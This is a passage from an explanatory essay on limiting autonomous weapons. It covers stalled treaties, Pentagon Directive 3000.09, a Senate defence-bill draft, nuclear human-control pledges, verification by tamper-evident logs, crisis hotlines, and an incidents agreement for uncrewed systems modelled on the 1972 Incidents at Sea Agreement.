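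Løvold thinks serious states must now seek a treaty elsewhere. Groups of states did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the *Guardian* that negotiators can finish a treaty within 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without them might discourage sales and slow the spread of the technology, but it could not stop American and Chinese swarms from clashing above the Taiwan Strait.

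A ban on autonomous weapons could also lose members that border countries outside it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. They had followed the treaty for years but now thought they might need mines. They would probably face similar pressure to leave a ban on autonomous weapons.

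Even voluntary rules may not bring in the strongest powers. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding statement of principles that stressed human control, BTW Media reports. The United States and China did not sign.

### American rules and the bill in Congress

A state can also set limits on itself, and the main American rule is still the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the term. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and testing must be realistic. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. That requirement probably does more for stability than the judgment standard, because it helps keep a malfunctioning weapon from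 spreading a fight across a border.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, so the safeguard is easiest to remove in a crisis. A later defence secretary could rewrite the whole policy without asking Congress.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of it into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the defence bill for 2027, which would give "appropriate" judgment more definite content:

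| Provision | What it could do in a crisis |
|---|---|
| Supervision by operators, with adequate monitoring data | Give an officer grounds to doubt the machine, if there is time |
| A means of intervention or termination | Let the owner end an exchange that began by mistake |
| Fail-safes that allow manual control | Keep that possible after a software fault, though perhaps not under jamming |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | Help the owner find out, and explain, why a weapon fired |
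| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Expose a shared flaw before it affects a whole fleet |
| A ban on using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Rule out an automated system of retaliation |

The United States would benefit from most of these rules even if no rival copied them. A weapon that its crew can stop wastes less ammunition and kills fewer allies. The repository is the clearest case, because if crews notice 20 near misses for every wrongful shot, an army that records both has 21 times as many cases to learn from as one that investigates only wrongful shots. A government has little reason to give up such rules for fear of falling behind.

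The draft has weak points too. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered.

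The committee finished its draft on 10 June. In early December 2026, Congress was still working on the annual defence bill, so none of these provisions was law, and House and Senate negotiators could still drop or change them. The directive remains the governing rule for now.

### A command built for speed

While Congress debates safeguards, the Pentagon is reorganising to get uncrewed weapons into service faster. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing the commander and 1 October for the command's first operations. A new combatant command needs legislation,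 but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if none is passed.

The command's mission statement describes building cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale, and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The passage Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment. Directive 3000.09 still applies to the command, but a commander judged by how many drones reach the front will be tempted to treat a six-month review as an obstacle. Judging the commander on wrongful shots and near misses as well would weaken that temptation.

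A single headquarters could also make oversight easier. One office could set the same rules for every drone that loses its link, and a foreign government would know whom to ask about a stray drone. The Senate committee's draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the committee evidently thinks that faster adoption and stricter supervision can go together. Whether they do will depend on what happens when a test result could delay a delivery.

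Suppliers have also tried to set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Such limits might keep an unreliable model out of a weapon for a while, but they are a poor basis for stability because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier and a rival government can't tell which conditions apply to which system.

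### What the nuclear pledges leave out

The United States, Britain and France promised in their main joint pledge, made in 2022, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. China made its commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

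The pledge by the three Western powers is broader because it includes the words "informing and executing". An early-warning system informs the decision, so a person arguably has to take part in that as well. But taking part is a low standard, which the Soviet warning system would have met during the false alarm of 1983 because Petrov was at its screen. The pledge does not prohibit an algorithm from detecting the attack, estimating its size and recommending a response, as long as people are involved along the way.

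The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could decide what counts as an attack and choose the targets for a reply, and a leader with ten minutes to decide could approve its plan without breaking the commitment. Neither pledge restricts conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces, such as a drone swarm that hunts for mobile missile launchers. Fear of such a swarm could push a country towards launching its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack.

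Governments with secure arsenals give up little by making these promises, because they would want a person to take the decision anyway. This makes the pledges believable without inspections, but also means they change behaviour very little. Russia took part in neither statement, and nor did North Korea or Pakistan, the two states that Horowitz named as perhaps vulnerable enough to want more automation.

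The subject also divides the UN's members. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. A resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems passed by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, so a government can promise human control and still vote against a resolution written by others.

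The newest promise is wider and vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has published a text or said how it would enforce the commitment.

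Taken literally, the promise would prevent little. It would allow a general to order 1,000 drones to search for targets on their own, because a human would have been involved in launching the operation. It also wouldn't cover a battery that shoots down a stray jet by itself, since that isn't a major operation, yet an unwanted war is more likely to begin with a small incident like that. The promise may still help officials in either country who want to resist a proposal for more automation, since they can now quote their own president.

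In the same week, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

### Why inspectors cannot see a human in the loop

Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on things that inspectors could count. A missile silo shows up in satellite pictures and takes months to build. Human oversight consists mostly of software settings, orders and habits, so a neighbouring country can't see whether a battery on the border waits for an officer's approval before firing, and the crew can change that setting in seconds. Inspectors who watched engineers install approved software would not know what the battery was running the next day. Even with a complete copy of the code, they would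 not know whether an officer who refused to fire would lose his job.

Inspectors can learn a little about human control from a weapon's hardware. A drone with no antenna or cable can't have a remote pilot, but a drone with an antenna may still operate without a pilot. If a separate lock on the trigger had a simple enough circuit, inspectors could also examine it, seal it, and check the seal later. But the owner would have to let a rival's experts handle its weapons, and it might keep other weapons, without locks, where the inspectors never go.

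States have other ways to reassure each other, and they differ in how much a suspicious rival can check for itself:

| Measure | What the rival can check alone | Could it work without trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Antennas, range and sealed locks | For those features only |
| Sealed logs | That nobody has altered a record since a given date | No, but they help a state that is telling the truth |
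| Demonstrations | That an operator is able to stop the weapon | No |
| Incident hotline | Whether the caller's forces stand down as well | Partly, if visible acts support the words |
| Published zones for automatic fire | Whether automatic fire seems to stay inside the zone | Partly, because a rival can't always tell automatic fire from an order |
| Rules of behaviour for encounters | How the other side's machines act near its own forces | Yes, while the machines are in view |

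### Logs that nobody can rewrite

The records that the Senate committee wants could reassure foreigners as well as Americans. In 2013, Jürgen Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a way to do this. Each weapon would keep a record of every attack, with the sensor picture, the computer's label, the name of the person who approved it and the time of approval. A hash function, a standard tool of cryptography, would turn the record into a short code. Changing a single letter of the record would change the code, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.

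Every evening the army sends a neutral body a code calculated from each of the day's attack records, but keeps the records secret. If a neighbour later complains about an attack, the army gives the neutral body only that record, and the neutral body recalculates the code. If the codes match, nobody has rewritten the record since the evening of the attack.

The neutral body could also ask for records at random. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks in a year, 2 per cent of them without human approval. A random sample of 100 records has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one unapproved attack. The army would therefore face a serious risk of exposure even if it kept the other 99 per cent of its records secret.

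This assumes that the records were true to begin with. An army that wanted to cheat could have its software add a false approval to every record, and the codes would then protect the false records. It could also leave some weapons out of the system. Logs are therefore most useful when both governments want to establish what happened, as they may after an accident and before either has retaliated.

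Demonstrations have a similar weakness. The owner of the border battery could invite the neighbour's officers to watch a crew cancel a launch. The officers would learn that the battery can wait for a person, but no number of demonstrations can show that it always does. A demonstration might still be worth holding, because the neighbour would know that a stop command exists and could demand its use as soon as shooting started.

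### Apologies that cost something

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel is too slow to interrupt machines that respond to each other every two seconds, but it could help leaders in the following hours, as they decide what the other side meant.

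The earlier numbers for the patrol jet show how much it might help. Its loss raised the neighbour's estimate of a coming attack from 0.1 to 0.5, and striking first looked better above 0.4. Suppose the battery's owner calls to apologise. A government that had fired by accident would do so 90 per cent of the time, but a government planning an attack might also do so, say 60 per cent of the time, to gain a few hours. By Bayes's rule, the neighbour's estimate falls to

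0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

The apology helps, but it only brings the neighbour's estimate back to the threshold. Now suppose the owner instead switches off the battery's radar and keeps its own bombers on the ground, where the neighbour can see them, so the neighbour does not have to rely on what it is told by telephone. If 80 per cent of innocent governments would do this but only 10 per cent of those planning an attack would, the estimate falls to about 0.11, close to where it was before the jet was lost.

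These acts are persuasive because they would be dangerous for a state that expected an attack, but that danger may also lead a nervous commander to refuse. Both governments could lower the risk by agreeing beforehand to each stand down part of their forces at the same time.

A channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, even though the balloon had no crew and the two countries were at peace. A government that has just lost a ship might be even less willing to talk, so the agreement should name officers who must answer at any hour, whatever their political leaders are saying in public.

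### Rules for machines that meet

Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement avoids much of the problem of verification. It is modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years in which their ships and aircraft had harassed and sometimes hit each other. The 1972 agreement required captains to signal their intentions and keep clear of the other side's formations, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each government gave several days' warning of dangerous activities at sea, and naval officers from the two countries met every year to review the incidents.

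Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, an American or Soviet captain could see from the bridge whether the other side's ship was obeying the rules. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or their weapons, or require inspections. Neither navy had to trust the other's motives, because both preferred a quiet voyage and, if the Soviet navy broke the rules, the American navy could complain at the next meeting or start harassing Soviet ships again.

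An agreement for uncrewed systems could work in the same way. It might forbid drone boats from coming within 500 metres of a crewed warship or approaching one head-on, and require them to turn away when they receive an agreed radio warning. The warship's crew could check each rule with radar and binoculars, without knowing whether a person or a program was steering. The owner would have to make sure that its boats obeyed, so it would have its own reason to test them and keep them within limits.

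The two governments on the imaginary border could add a signal for aircraft that have strayed. The jet's crew would broadcast it when they noticed their mistake, and the battery would hold fire on any slow object that was broadcasting it and moving away from the base. A cruise missile could imitate the signal, but it could not hit the base while moving away from it. A system that launches after two seconds would fire before this rule could help, so the neighbour would also want to know where automatic fire applied.

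Such an agreement would not reveal a swarm hidden in barns a hundred kilometres inland, and a government planning a surprise attack would obey the rules until it attacked. But drones coming closer than the agreed distance would then be a clearer warning than they would be without an agreement, when close approaches happen every week.

These rules also don't require any state to give up weapons, so a state that fears falling behind loses very little by accepting them. The Americans and the Soviets signed theirs in Moscow in May 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam and the North Vietnamese were firing Soviet weapons at the planes.
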